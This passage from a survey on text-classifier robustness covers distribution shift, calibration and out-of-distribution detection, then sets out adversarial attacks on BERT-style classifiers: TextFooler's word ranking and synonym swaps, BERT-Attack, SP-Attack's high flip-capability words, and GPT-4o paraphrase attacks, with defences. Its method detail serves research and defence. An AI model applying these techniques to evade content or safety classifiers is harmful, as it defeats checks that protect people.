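The convolutional network and BERT-base are almost equally accurate on IMDb when trained on it, but BERT-base is 6.5 points more accurate there when both are trained on SST-2. Testing only on data from the training source would not have shown this advantage. When the models are trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2, the bag-of-words model and the convolutional network lose only 2.3 points, less than any of the encoders, though they are still less accurate. So the encoders are consistently more accurate on unfamiliar reviews, but they don't always lose less accuracy.

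The advantage was much larger in rating how similar two sentences are. When models trained on image captions were tested on video captions instead, a recurrent network's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.76 to 0.38, while BERT-base's fell from 0.92 to 0.90. But BERT-base's correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70 when it was trained on news headlines and tested on longer news sentences.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that some shifts in the data hardly changed BERT-base's accuracy. When they trained it on Yelp reviews of restaurants serving one cuisine and tested it on reviews of three others, accuracy changed by at most two points. When they trained it for natural language inference on telephone conversations and tested it on letters or face-to-face conversations, accuracy changed by less than a point. However, there was a large drop when they trained it on Amazon reviews of baby clothes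 and tested it on reviews of music.

Larger versions of BERT were not more robust, and distillation sometimes made models less robust. RoBERTa was more robust than BERT-large, and Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this partly to its larger and more varied pre-training data. They note that the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because one set of fixed word vectors was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on only about 3 billion.

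The benefit of pre-training may also depend on how the data changes. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models on noisy data and found that pre-trained transformers were less robust than traditional models.

### Average accuracy and the worst group

Koh and colleagues used CivilComments, a dataset of comments on online news articles, to study changes of population. Crowd workers had labelled each comment as toxic or non-toxic and recorded which of eight identities it mentioned, which may not be the writer's own. Splitting each identity by label gives 16 groups, such as non-toxic comments that mention Muslims. A classifier's worst-group accuracy is its lowest accuracy on any of these groups.

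Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on 269,038 comments with five random seeds. Its accuracy averaged 92.2% on the test set but 56.0% on the worst group. The model recognised 57.4% of toxic comments that mention religions other than Christianity and Islam, one of its weakest groups.

Much of this gap had little to do with identities, because the classifier missed many toxic comments in general. Showing it toxic and harmless comments equally often during training, without any information about identities, raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% and lowered average accuracy to 89.8%. Worst-group training on the two labels gave nearly the same result. Four methods that also used mentions of Black people did not clearly improve on this, with worst-group accuracy between 65.6% and 70.0%.

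The differences between identities are easier to see after this correction. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the classifiers with worst-group training on the two labels.

| Identity mentioned | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Christian | 92.6 | 69.2 |
| Female | 90.0 | 73.7 |
| Male | 88.4 | 75.1 |
| Other religions | 87.4 | 72.0 |
| Muslim | 80.7 | 72.1 |
| LGBTQ | 76.0 | 73.7 |
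| White | 73.4 | 78.8 |
| Black | 72.2 | 79.6 |

The classifiers wrongly flagged about 28% of the harmless comments that mention Black people and 7% of those that mention Christians. They may have learned to treat identity words as signs of toxicity, or the comments that mention Black people may be harder to judge. Koh and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations by training on each group alone, because comments mentioning Black people made up less than 4% of the training data.

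*A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), which describes models for a public toxicity-scoring service, reports a much smaller gap between average and worst-group accuracy than DistilBERT's. However, it measures accuracy on eight groups instead of 16. If those groups combine toxic and harmless comments, a group's accuracy can be high even when the classifier misses many toxic comments, because most of the comments are harmless. For example, a classifier that recognised 57% of the toxic comments about other religions and 95% of the harmless ones would be 89% accurate on the two together.

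### Losses by task, and methods meant to reduce them

In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained models on the original data for eight GLUE tasks and added 15 test datasets from other sources. BERT-base's average score fell from 82.1 on the ordinary tests to 64.1 on the new ones. The table compares BERT-base with people and with ELECTRA-large, the best encoder tested, which was pre-trained to identify replaced tokens. The human labellers received instructions and a few examples from the original dataset before labelling the new texts.

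| Training task | People | BERT-base | ELECTRA-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 92.4 | 89.4 | 94.7 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 84.1 | 70.9 | 76.9 |
| Whether a text answers a question (QNLI) | 81.1 | 78.3 | 80.4 |
| Inference, small dataset (RTE) | 86.5 | 59.5 | 78.7 |
| Paraphrases in news (MRPC) | 79.3 | 61.8 | 70.0 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 78.5 | 67.5 | 77.2 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 80.3 | 67.7 | 81.1 |
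| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 59.0 | 17.7 | 37.9 |

BERT-base trained on SST-2 for sentiment scored only two or three points lower on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian shop Flipkart than it usually does on SST-2. In BOSS, T5's score fell by 33 points on average when it moved from Amazon to other sources. BOSS includes tweets, neutral texts and deliberately hard sentences, and these differences affect the score more than whether the task is still called sentiment classification.

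Human scores also fell, from 87.1 to 80.1, so some of the new texts are harder or their labels follow different rules. The RTE tests also include HANS, which was built to expose a shortcut, so the change of source doesn't fully explain BERT-base's low score there.

Yuan and colleagues tested five methods meant to make classifiers more robust. EDA creates extra training texts by replacing, inserting, swapping or deleting words. FreeLB trains on slightly altered embeddings chosen to increase the loss. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets right. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct label to the others. The ensemble method trains the classifier alongside a biased model, much as product-of-experts training does. Each table cell gives accuracy on the original dataset, then average accuracy on three shifted datasets.

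| Training | Sentiment | Toxicity | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 90.9 / 57.5 | 87.2 / 63.4 | 89.4 / 45.5 |
| EDA | 91.7 / 56.7 | 87.2 / 63.4 | 65.6 / 42.4 |
| FreeLB | 91.4 / 57.5 | 85.6 / 64.6 | 89.8 / 46.9 |
| Focal loss | 91.0 / 57.7 | 87.1 / 62.6 | 89.2 / 46.4 |
| Label smoothing | 90.2 / 56.6 | 86.7 / 62.8 | 89.7 / 46.2 |
| Ensemble | 50.7 / 53.4 | 83.0 / 57.8 | 77.7 / 23.6 |

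None of the methods improved the average by more than 1.4 points. FreeLB was the best, and its largest gain in these tasks was 6.1 points on AdvCivil, a set of adversarially edited comments. But the paper gives two scores for plain fine-tuning on AdvCivil, 57.5% and 50.7%, so ordinary variation between training runs could produce a gain of that size. EDA's toxicity scores are identical to those of plain fine-tuning on all four datasets, which is probably a copying error.

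It is also somewhat unclear which model produced these scores. The paper attributes them to T5-base, but the plain sentiment scores match those it reports for T5-large. The experiments still suggest that general-purpose methods don't reliably reduce losses on shifted data.

Models that scored better on the original dataset usually also scored better on shifted data. Yuan and colleagues compared the two scores while varying model size and the amount of training. For sentiment, accuracy on shifted data rose more slowly than accuracy on the original Amazon data. On ANLI, an inference dataset that people wrote to fool models, accuracy first fell and then rose. The researchers suggest that models rely on cues such as word overlap before they learn the task better. On AdvCivil, accuracy fell as accuracy on ordinary comments rose.

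*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa to distinguish machine-written from human-written text. The model matched or beat specialised detectors on test data from the benchmark it was trained on, but did far worse on other benchmarks, even when it was trained on several benchmarks together.

### Drift over time

To isolate the effect of time, Koh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on a million Yelp reviews from 2006 to 2013 and tested it on reviews from 2014 to 2019. The later reviews were evidently easier, since the classifier predicted the right star rating for 76.0% of them, compared with 71.4% in the training period. But it was consistently worse on the later reviews than a BERT-base trained on reviews from 2014 to 2019, with the largest gap, about three points, in 2018. The same kind of test on Amazon reviews found a maximum loss of 1.1 points.

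These losses are small for a classifier up to six years out of date. Words such as "delicious" and "rude" probably mean much the same in restaurant reviews from one year to the next. Toxicity may change faster, as Koh and colleagues warn, because new events and insults can appear within months. CivilComments can't be used to test this, since most of its comments date from a single year.

A related experiment tested a Yelp classifier on reviewers it had not seen in training. Its average accuracy was 71.5%, but its accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile was only 56%. With just 25 reviews per reviewer, chance alone would put the tenth percentile at about 60%, so accuracy varied slightly more between reviewers than chance would explain. The tenth-percentile accuracy was also 56% for reviewers who had appeared in training, so the low figure was not due to the reviewers being unfamiliar.

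### Can fine-tuning damage useful features?

Fine-tuning updates the whole encoder using texts from one source. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), by Ananya Kumar and colleagues, argues that this can make a model perform worse on other data than training only the classification head would. They prove a version of this for linear networks and use a toy example to show the mechanism.

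Let x₁ measure how much a review praises the food and x₂ how much it praises the delivery. A tiny encoder combines them into one feature, and the head multiplies that feature by v:

output = v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂).

Suppose both kinds of praise should count equally, so the right output is x₁ + x₂. Pre-training has produced the perfect feature, b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the new head starts at v = 0. The training reviews mention only food, so x₂ is always 0.

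If only the head is trained, v rises to 1 and the output is right for both food and delivery. In full fine-tuning, each step changes the weights by

Δb₁ = −η · error · v · x₁,  Δb₂ = −η · error · v · x₂,  Δv = −η · error · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂).

Since x₂ is always 0, b₂ never changes. But b₁ and v rise together until their product is 1. With small steps, this happens at b₁ = 1.27 and v = 0.79. The output for food is then exactly right, but praise for delivery counts for only 0.79, because the head has adjusted to a feature that changed only for familiar texts.

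Ananya Kumar and colleagues prove that, in directions the training data doesn't cover, fine-tuning does worse than training only the head, provided that the pre-trained features are good. They propose training the head with the encoder frozen, then fine-tuning the whole model. In the example, the first stage brings the head to v = 1, where the error is zero, so the second stage changes nothing. In a real task, some error remains and the encoder still adapts, but starting with a working head disrupts it less. In their experiments, the two-stage method was more accurate on both familiar and shifted data.

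Evidence that the effect occurs in text classifiers is weak. Yang and colleagues compared the three approaches with RoBERTa-base on MNLI. Training only the head gave low accuracy on both the original and the shifted data, unlike in the earlier results on images. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes good features and an encoder's summary vector is poor before fine-tuning. The two-stage method was slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning, but a slight gain with one encoder on one task isn't enough to confirm that distortion was the problem.

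Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MNLI moves the vectors of MNLI sentences more than those of Wikipedia sentences. This finding fits the mechanism better, but it doesn't show a loss of accuracy.

### Confidence on shifted data

A classifier that loses accuracy is less dangerous if its confidence falls too, because a person can then check the doubtful cases. Calibration is the match between confidence, the probability a classifier gives its chosen label, and how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares the two within each bin:

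ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · | accuracy(b) − confidence(b) |,

where n_b is the number of texts in bin b and N the total. Here is an invented example with 100 reviews:

| Bin | Reviews | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65% | 20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 65–85% | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Over 85% | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The error is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.10. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the classifier is overconfident.

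Temperature scaling corrects confidence after training. It divides the head's scores by a number T before the softmax,

p = softmax(z / T),

and developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out texts. For the review with scores of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 0, the probability of four stars is 59% at T = 1 and 39% at T = 2. The predicted label stays the same because dividing all the scores by T doesn't change their order. The method's weakness under shift is that a T chosen on familiar texts may be wrong for new ones.

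In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa on inference, paraphrase detection and commonsense reasoning. Both models were well calibrated on data from the same source as their training data. On data from other sources, their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of the baseline models. Temperature scaling further reduced the error on data from the training source, and label smoothing reduced it on data from other sources.

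Later work is less reassuring. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) describes a study in which classifiers were overconfident on unfamiliar texts that contained keywords from the training data. A classifier that relies on such keywords could therefore make errors that no confidence threshold would catch. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, the fine-tuned RoBERTa gave one of its two labels a probability of at least 95% for 99.4% of 10,000 texts from subject areas left out of its training. Confidence that is nearly always this high is of little use for deciding which texts a person should check.

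Expected calibration error can be low even when a classifier's confidence does not help anyone find its mistakes. In the example above, the classifier is right on 73 of the 100 reviews, so if it gave a confidence of 73% for every review, its expected calibration error would be zero. *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) therefore proposed a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong predictions. In its experiments on question answering, temperature scaling lowered expected calibration error on both familiar and unfamiliar data but did not improve the new measure.

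Sending low-confidence texts to a moderator may not help every group either. Koh and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jones and colleagues, who found that letting a classifier abstain when it is unsure can lower accuracy on minority groups even further.

### Texts that belong to no known label

A sentiment classifier assigns a label to any text, even a motorcycle advertisement. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether low confidence could be used to detect such texts. They fine-tuned models on SST-2 and gave them film reviews mixed with texts from five unrelated datasets, including newsgroup posts and image captions. They then set the confidence threshold so that it caught 95% of the unrelated texts and counted how many film reviews it wrongly flagged.

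| Model | Film reviews flagged by mistake (%) |
|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 92.2 |
| Bag of words | 88.4 |
| Convolutional network | 66.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.0 |
| DistilBERT | 42.5 |
| BERT-base | 33.0 |
| BERT-large | 30.5 |

Flagging texts at random would give a false alarm rate of 95%, so the first two models were barely better than that. The encoders did much better, but BERT-base's rate of 33% is still high. With 1,000 film reviews and 50 unrelated texts, it would catch about 48 of the unrelated texts but also wrongly flag about 330 of the reviews.

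More accurate classifiers weren't necessarily better at telling unrelated texts from reviews. RoBERTa-large had more false alarms than BERT-base, although it ranked unrelated texts below reviews slightly more often (88.7% of pairs against 88.1%).

Texts that belong to none of the known categories are probably harder to detect when they resemble those categories, which may be why RoBERTa-base missed so many of the CLINC150 requests that belonged to no intent.

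### Large language models on shifted data

A prompted language model hasn't been fine-tuned on one source of labelled texts, so its accuracy might fall less when the source changes. Yuan and colleagues compared fine-tuned T5 with text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, two OpenAI models prompted with a few examples from the original dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the original dataset first for each task.

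| Task | Dataset | Fine-tuned T5 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon (original) | 90.9 | 84.6 | 87.8 |
| | DynaSent | 47.4 | 74.9 | 77.2 |
| | SemEval | 49.9 | 68.9 | 65.3 |
| | SST | 75.2 | 77.2 | 75.1 |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments (original) | 88.6 | 78.2 | 60.2 |
| | AdvCivil | 50.7 | 66.0 | 80.6 |
| | Implicit Hate | 62.3 | 62.0 | 54.7 |
| | ToxiGen | 65.7 | 77.0 | 76.1 |
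| Inference | MNLI (original) | 89.4 | 71.2 | 68.1 |
| | ANLI | 36.2 | 50.9 | 49.5 |
| | ContractNLI | 37.1 | 55.3 | 49.6 |
| | WANLI | 63.3 | 53.3 | 49.5 |

T5 did best on all three original datasets. On the nine shifted datasets, text-davinci-003 outperformed T5 on seven, and gpt-3.5-turbo outperformed T5 on six. Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is preferable for familiar data and prompting for unfamiliar data.

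However, the researchers had chosen the shifted datasets partly because a fine-tuned model did badly on them, which puts T5 at a disadvantage. They did not test the language models on IMDb or Yelp, where T5 had scored about 90%. The comparison would be fairer if they had chosen the datasets without looking at any model's results.

The datasets may not have been new to the language models, either. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the models' pre-training covered so much public text that nobody could tell which test sets it included. If it included the test texts with their labels, a high score could reflect memorization. ToxiGen and WANLI also consist of texts written with GPT-3, so their style may have been familiar to later OpenAI models. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) has the same problem and simply states the assumption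 that its test data are unfamiliar to the models.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* describes language models as fairly resilient to mild shifts but liable to fail abruptly on severe ones, such as a different language or highly specialised jargon. Valdes Gonzalez recommends fine-tuned encoders as the default for classification with fixed labels, and language models where the set of labels changes quickly. But the accuracy comparison behind this advice used test sets that matched the encoders' training data. The other 2025 and 2026 comparisons, which cover emotions, intents and topics, also provide little evidence of how a fine-tuned encoder and a prompted model compare after the source changes.

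Leakage can affect encoders too, especially those of the ModernBERT generation, which were pre-trained on hundreds of times as much text as BERT. Yuan and colleagues note that a shift in time is the only one that can be confirmed for a language model, because a text written after its pre-training data was collected can't have been in that data. A clean comparison would therefore use reviews written after both models' pre-training, with ratings from the website that supplied the encoder's fine-tuning data. A second test set from another website would add a change of source. A classifier trained on that website's reviews, tested on the same set, would show how much of any drop in performance came from harder texts.

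## Adversarial inputs and defences

In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately edits a text until a classifier changes its label. The edited text is an adversarial example if a reader would still give it the original label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes an example in which a BERT classifier fine-tuned on film reviews changed its label for "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" when "film" was replaced with "films".

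### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker can see, which edits are allowed, and who judges whether an edited text keeps its meaning. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the outputs, which may include probabilities or only labels. An attacker who can't submit texts can craft examples that fool a different classifier and hope they also fool the target.

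Adversarial edits range from one changed letter to a rewritten sentence. Morris and colleagues list four constraints that an attack may have to meet, depending on the attacker's purpose: keep the meaning, add no grammatical errors, change few characters, and look unaltered to a reader. Someone hiding copied passages from a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but people who download pirated documents may not care whether the text looks altered.

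Attack programs usually check whether an edit has preserved the text's meaning by comparing the vectors that a separate sentence encoder produces for the original and edited versions. This is fast, but an adversarial example is defined by how readers understand the text, so only people can confirm that an attack worked.

Some people have an obvious motive to manipulate a classifier's output. Schwab and Kriebel (2026), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, studied models that predict loan defaults partly from descriptions written by the borrowers. Small changes that preserved the meaning could substantially alter the models' output. Classifiers that screen text for AI systems also face people who want to evade them.

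Researchers report the results in two ways. Suppose a classifier labels 920 of 1,000 texts correctly, and an attack flips 690 of those. The attack success rate is 690/920, or 75%. The accuracy under attack is the share of all the texts that are still right, 230/1,000, or 23%. In general,

accuracy under attack = ordinary accuracy × (1 − attack success).

If a worse classifier labels 600 texts correctly and the attack makes it mislabel 450 of them, the attack success rate is the same, but accuracy under attack is only 15%.

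### TextFooler on a film review

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that uses the classifier's probabilities. One example is a sentence from a negative review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which changed a recurrent network's label.

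TextFooler begins its search by ranking words by how much deleting each one lowers the probability of the current label, much as some explanation methods do. If a deletion flips the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score. It leaves out common function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

TextFooler then looks up the highest-ranked word's 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors built to keep synonyms close together and antonyms apart. It discards neighbours that fall below a similarity threshold or are a different part of speech from the original. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and discards those that move the sentence's vector too far.

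If any surviving candidate flips the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability most and goes on to the next word. With invented probabilities, the search might run like this:

| Replacement | Probability of "negative" afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| "contrived" → "engineered" | 0.72 |
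| "totally" → "fully" | 0.58 |
| "situations" → "circumstances" | 0.45 |

Much of the attack's effect comes from using the ranking to choose which words to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy on film sentences fell from 86.0% to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking.

A greedy search, which chooses changes one word at a time, can miss a better combination. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a proof that greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible result for certain convolutional and recurrent classifiers, but the proof doesn't cover BERT.

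### What BERT-Attack changes

A list of synonyms takes no account of the sentence around the word. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead generates substitutes with a second copy of BERT that has not been fine-tuned. The method ranks the words by masking them one at a time, then runs the second BERT on the complete sentence and takes its most probable words at each position.

The sentence is left unmasked at this stage because the proposed words then tend to be closer in meaning to the original. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. Leaving the sentence unmasked also saves time, because a single pass gives candidates for every position.

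BERT doesn't separate synonyms from antonyms, since "good" and "bad" fit the same contexts. For sentiment tasks, Li and colleagues used a dictionary to remove antonyms from the candidate replacement words, but they concede that the remaining candidates can still include antonyms or unrelated words.

The table gives results for attacks on fine-tuned BERT classifiers. For each attack, it shows accuracy under attack (%), the share of words changed (%) and the average number of texts submitted to the classifier. In the two inference tasks, the attacks edited only the hypothesis.

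| Task | Ordinary accuracy (%) | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 90.9 | 13.6 / 6.1 / 1,134 | 11.4 / 4.4 / 454 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.6 | 6.6 / 12.8 / 743 | 5.1 / 4.1 / 273 |
| News topics (AG) | 94.2 | 12.5 / 22.0 / 357 | 10.6 / 15.4 / 213 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 89.4 | 4.0 / 18.5 / 60 | 7.4 / 12.4 / 16 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 85.1 | 9.6 / 15.2 / 78 | 7.9 / 8.8 / 19 |

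Both attacks reduce accuracy to far below chance, and BERT-Attack does so with fewer changes and fewer queries. The film reviews average 215 words, so a 4.4% change alters nine or ten words, which is more than the percentage may suggest.

Pre-training gave some protection. On the same film reviews, TextFooler reduced accuracy to 0.0% for a convolutional network, 0.3% for a recurrent network and 13.6% for BERT.

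Attackers who can't query their target do much worse, at least on sentiment classification. When Li and colleagues gave BERT-large film reviews edited to fool BERT-base, it still labelled 86% correctly. It labelled only 43% of the edited MNLI pairs correctly, so adversarial examples transferred far better on inference.

### Whether the edits keep the meaning

All these rates are calculated on the assumption that the edited texts still deserve their original labels. Jin and colleagues had two human judges check 100 examples for each of two tasks. The judges' labels for the edited texts matched those for the originals 92% of the time on film sentences and 85% on SNLI. The judges also rated the edited sentences as mostly similar in meaning to the originals. However, the film examples came from attacks on a recurrent network, not on BERT.

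Li and colleagues had three annotators label a mix of original and edited texts. The majority vote matched the official label for 91% of original film reviews and 85% of edited ones. On MNLI, agreement fell from 90% for original texts to 70% for edited ones, which suggests that about a fifth of the edits changed the correct label or made it unclear.

One of their showcase examples is also doubtful. When the premise "Some rooms have balconies" became "Many rooms have balconies", BERT's label for the hypothesis that all the rooms have balconies changed from "contradiction" to "neutral". Neutral is defensible for either premise, since saying that some or many rooms have balconies doesn't establish whether the others do.

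Morris and colleagues argued that asking people whether two sentences are "similar" is too lenient, because sentences that differ by one word look similar even if they mean different things. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of an older attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70.

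The TextFooler attack can change the meaning of the text it edits. In one example, it turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and most readers would agree with the new label. In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors after the edit than before. People shown a mix of original and edited sentences from film reviews could tell which were which 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

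Morris and colleagues tested how much TextFooler depended on bad edits by keeping its search method and tightening its filters. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences, using human ratings to help choose these thresholds, and rejected any edit that added a grammatical error. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT.

| Dataset | Attack success, original filters (%) | Attack success, strict filters (%) | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, strict |
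|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 85.0 | 13.9 | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Film sentences (MR) | 86.6 | 10.6 | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 94.5 | 7.2 | – | – |
| Inference (MNLI) | 95.1 | 14.8 | – | – |

If BERT's ordinary accuracy on film sentences is 86%, an attack success rate of 10.6% lowers it to about 77%, rather than to 11.5%. The word threshold had the largest effect. Removing it raised the success rate on film sentences to 52.9%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%.

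The experiment shows that most of TextFooler's reported success depended on lenient filters. The low success rates don't prove that BERT is robust, because a filter strict enough to stop most bad edits will also stop some good ones, and the search only tried swapping single words for near-synonyms.

Differences in filters can also distort comparisons between attacks. TextFooler had appeared to beat the genetic algorithm only because its filters were looser. When both used the same filters on film sentences, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often (95.0% to 91.1% with lenient filters and 12.0% to 10.6% with strict ones), though it needed over forty times as many queries. BERT-Attack's lead over TextFooler may also be misleading, because the two choose and filter substitute words differently.

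Later studies with more human checking support the objection. To build the benchmark AdvGLUE in 2021, Boxin Wang and colleagues ran many attacks on GLUE tasks and had people check the results. They left out about 90% of the examples because these either changed the meaning or misled the annotators as well. In 2023, Salijona Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 people about edited texts and concluded that existing word-level attacks would be impractical wherever a person reads the text, because people notice the edits too often.

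### Typing errors

Readers can usually recover the intended word from a misspelling, but a BERT classifier may not, because its tokenizer splits an unfamiliar spelling into pieces that have little to do with the original word. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* shows a sentence whose predicted topic changes after a single-letter edit.

Typos chosen by an attacker harm BERT classifiers more than random ones. In the CheckList tests, swapping two random neighbouring letters changed BERT's label in about 5% of cases. Danish Pruthi and colleagues (2019) searched for the most harmful single-character edit, which cut the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier from 90.3% to 45.8%. A separate network that corrected the spelling before classification raised accuracy to 75%.

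### One word at a time

Many successful attacks change just one word. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2025), in *Single Word Change Is All You Need*, found that one-word edits made up 17% of TextFooler's successes on news topics and 49% on film reviews. The same words recurred across attacks. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly made classifiers label business stories as technology stories.

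They define a word's flip capability κ(w) as the share of correctly classified texts whose label changes when w replaces some word in the text. Robustness ρ is the share of all pairs of a text and a word in which no such replacement changes the label, so

ρ = 1 − average of κ(w) over the vocabulary.

Researchers tried every word in a BERT-base classifier's vocabulary of about 30,000 entries in every position of each text, to measure exactly what share of texts each word could flip to a different label (κ). This took 197 hours on one graphics processor for news topics and 115 for film reviews. The top 0.1% of words, about 30, could flip as much as 38.7% of news texts and 49.4% of film reviews.

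The second figure is a share of texts. MIT's news account (Chandler (2025), *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*) wrongly describes it as a share of reversals, with 0.1% of the vocabulary accounting for almost half of them. On film reviews ρ was 83.8%, so an average word could flip 16.2% of the texts. Even if the top 0.1% of words flipped every review, they would make up only 0.1/16.2, or 0.6%, of the word-review pairs in which a flip is possible. Most other words can flip reviews too, and 95% of the words in the vocabulary could each flip at least 12.4% of them.

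Many of these flips are correct. κ measures how sensitive the classifier is to single words, and some of that sensitivity is desirable. It ignores meaning, so replacing "wonderful" with "awful" counts against the classifier even when the new label is right.

The attack built on κ, called SP-Attack, does check meaning. To save time, it estimates the effect of each swap from a gradient instead of running the classifier:

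log p(after the swap) ≈ log p + g · (e_new − e_old),

where p is the probability of the right label, g its logarithm's gradient with respect to the word's embedding, and e_new and e_old are the embeddings of the two words. (The actual procedure puts a mask token at the position first and takes the gradient there.) After checking the most promising swaps, the program keeps the 50 words with the highest flip capability. It tries them at different positions in a text and selects a flip that is fluent and close to the original. Preparing the word list requires white-box access, but anyone who gets hold of the list can use it without seeing inside the classifier.

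SP-Attack succeeded on 82.7% of news texts and 93.5% of film reviews. Human annotators judged that its edits kept the original label 87% of the time on news and 93% on film reviews, compared with 80% and 69% for TextFooler. If those samples are representative, SP-Attack succeeded while keeping the original label on about 72% of news texts and 87% of film reviews.

This is far above the rates that Morris and colleagues found with strict filters, but Xu and colleagues required a sentence similarity of only 0.8, instead of 0.98, and their annotators checked whether the label still applied. A business story altered to include "online" may change slightly in meaning and still be a business story. The looser standard is the relevant one for an attacker who only wants the story filed under technology, but showing that the classifier treats two equivalent sentences differently requires the stricter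 one.

### Paraphrases written by a language model

Morris and colleagues left open how well BERT would handle good paraphrases of whole sentences, which large language models have since made easy to produce. In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) used GPT-4o to rewrite sentences from financial news and tested FinBERT, a BERT model for financial text, and FinGPT, a larger generative model. The rewriting changed both models' sentiment labels for a substantial proportion of the sentences in three public datasets.

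In the version published in 2026, GPT-4o wrote 25 paraphrases of each sentence. The program gave priority to paraphrases whose vectors were close to the original sentence's in GPT-4o but far from it in the target model, and GPT-4o then checked that the sentiment was the same. FinBERT's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0%, and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%. These figures come from a newsletter's review of that version, tommijohnsen's *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*.

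The newsletter calls the attack black-box, while Leippold and Turetken call it white-box. White-box fits better because the attack requires the target's internal vectors, though not its gradients.

FinBERT's starting accuracy overstates how well it handles new text, because these sentences come from the dataset it was fine-tuned on. The attack's success rate on them is only about 27%, well below TextFooler's, but its paraphrases are likely to be more natural than TextFooler's substitutions. On two datasets new to FinBERT, the attack changed about half of the model's predictions. It is uncertain how many of the paraphrases a finance professional would accept as equivalent to the originals, because GPT-4o did the check described in the review.

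Some failures look like the shortcuts that other tests have exposed. FinBERT gave the positive label when a company's loss "narrowed" but the negative label when the loss "fell". It apparently associates "fell" with bad news, regardless of what is falling.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on attacked texts. Ideally, training would minimise the loss on the worst allowed version of each text,

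min_θ average over (x, y) of max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} L(f_θ(x′), y),

where S(x) is the set of allowed versions of text x, y is the label, f_θ the classifier with weights θ, and L the loss. Finding the true maximum is too expensive, so developers use whatever an attack finds.

The simplest defence is to run an attack once, add the examples that fool the classifier to the training set with their original labels, and train again. Jin and colleagues found that this raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 11.5% to 18.7% on film-review sentences and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Li and colleagues got a larger gain with BERT-Attack on MNLI, where accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% to 23.1% while accuracy on unaltered inputs fell by half a point.

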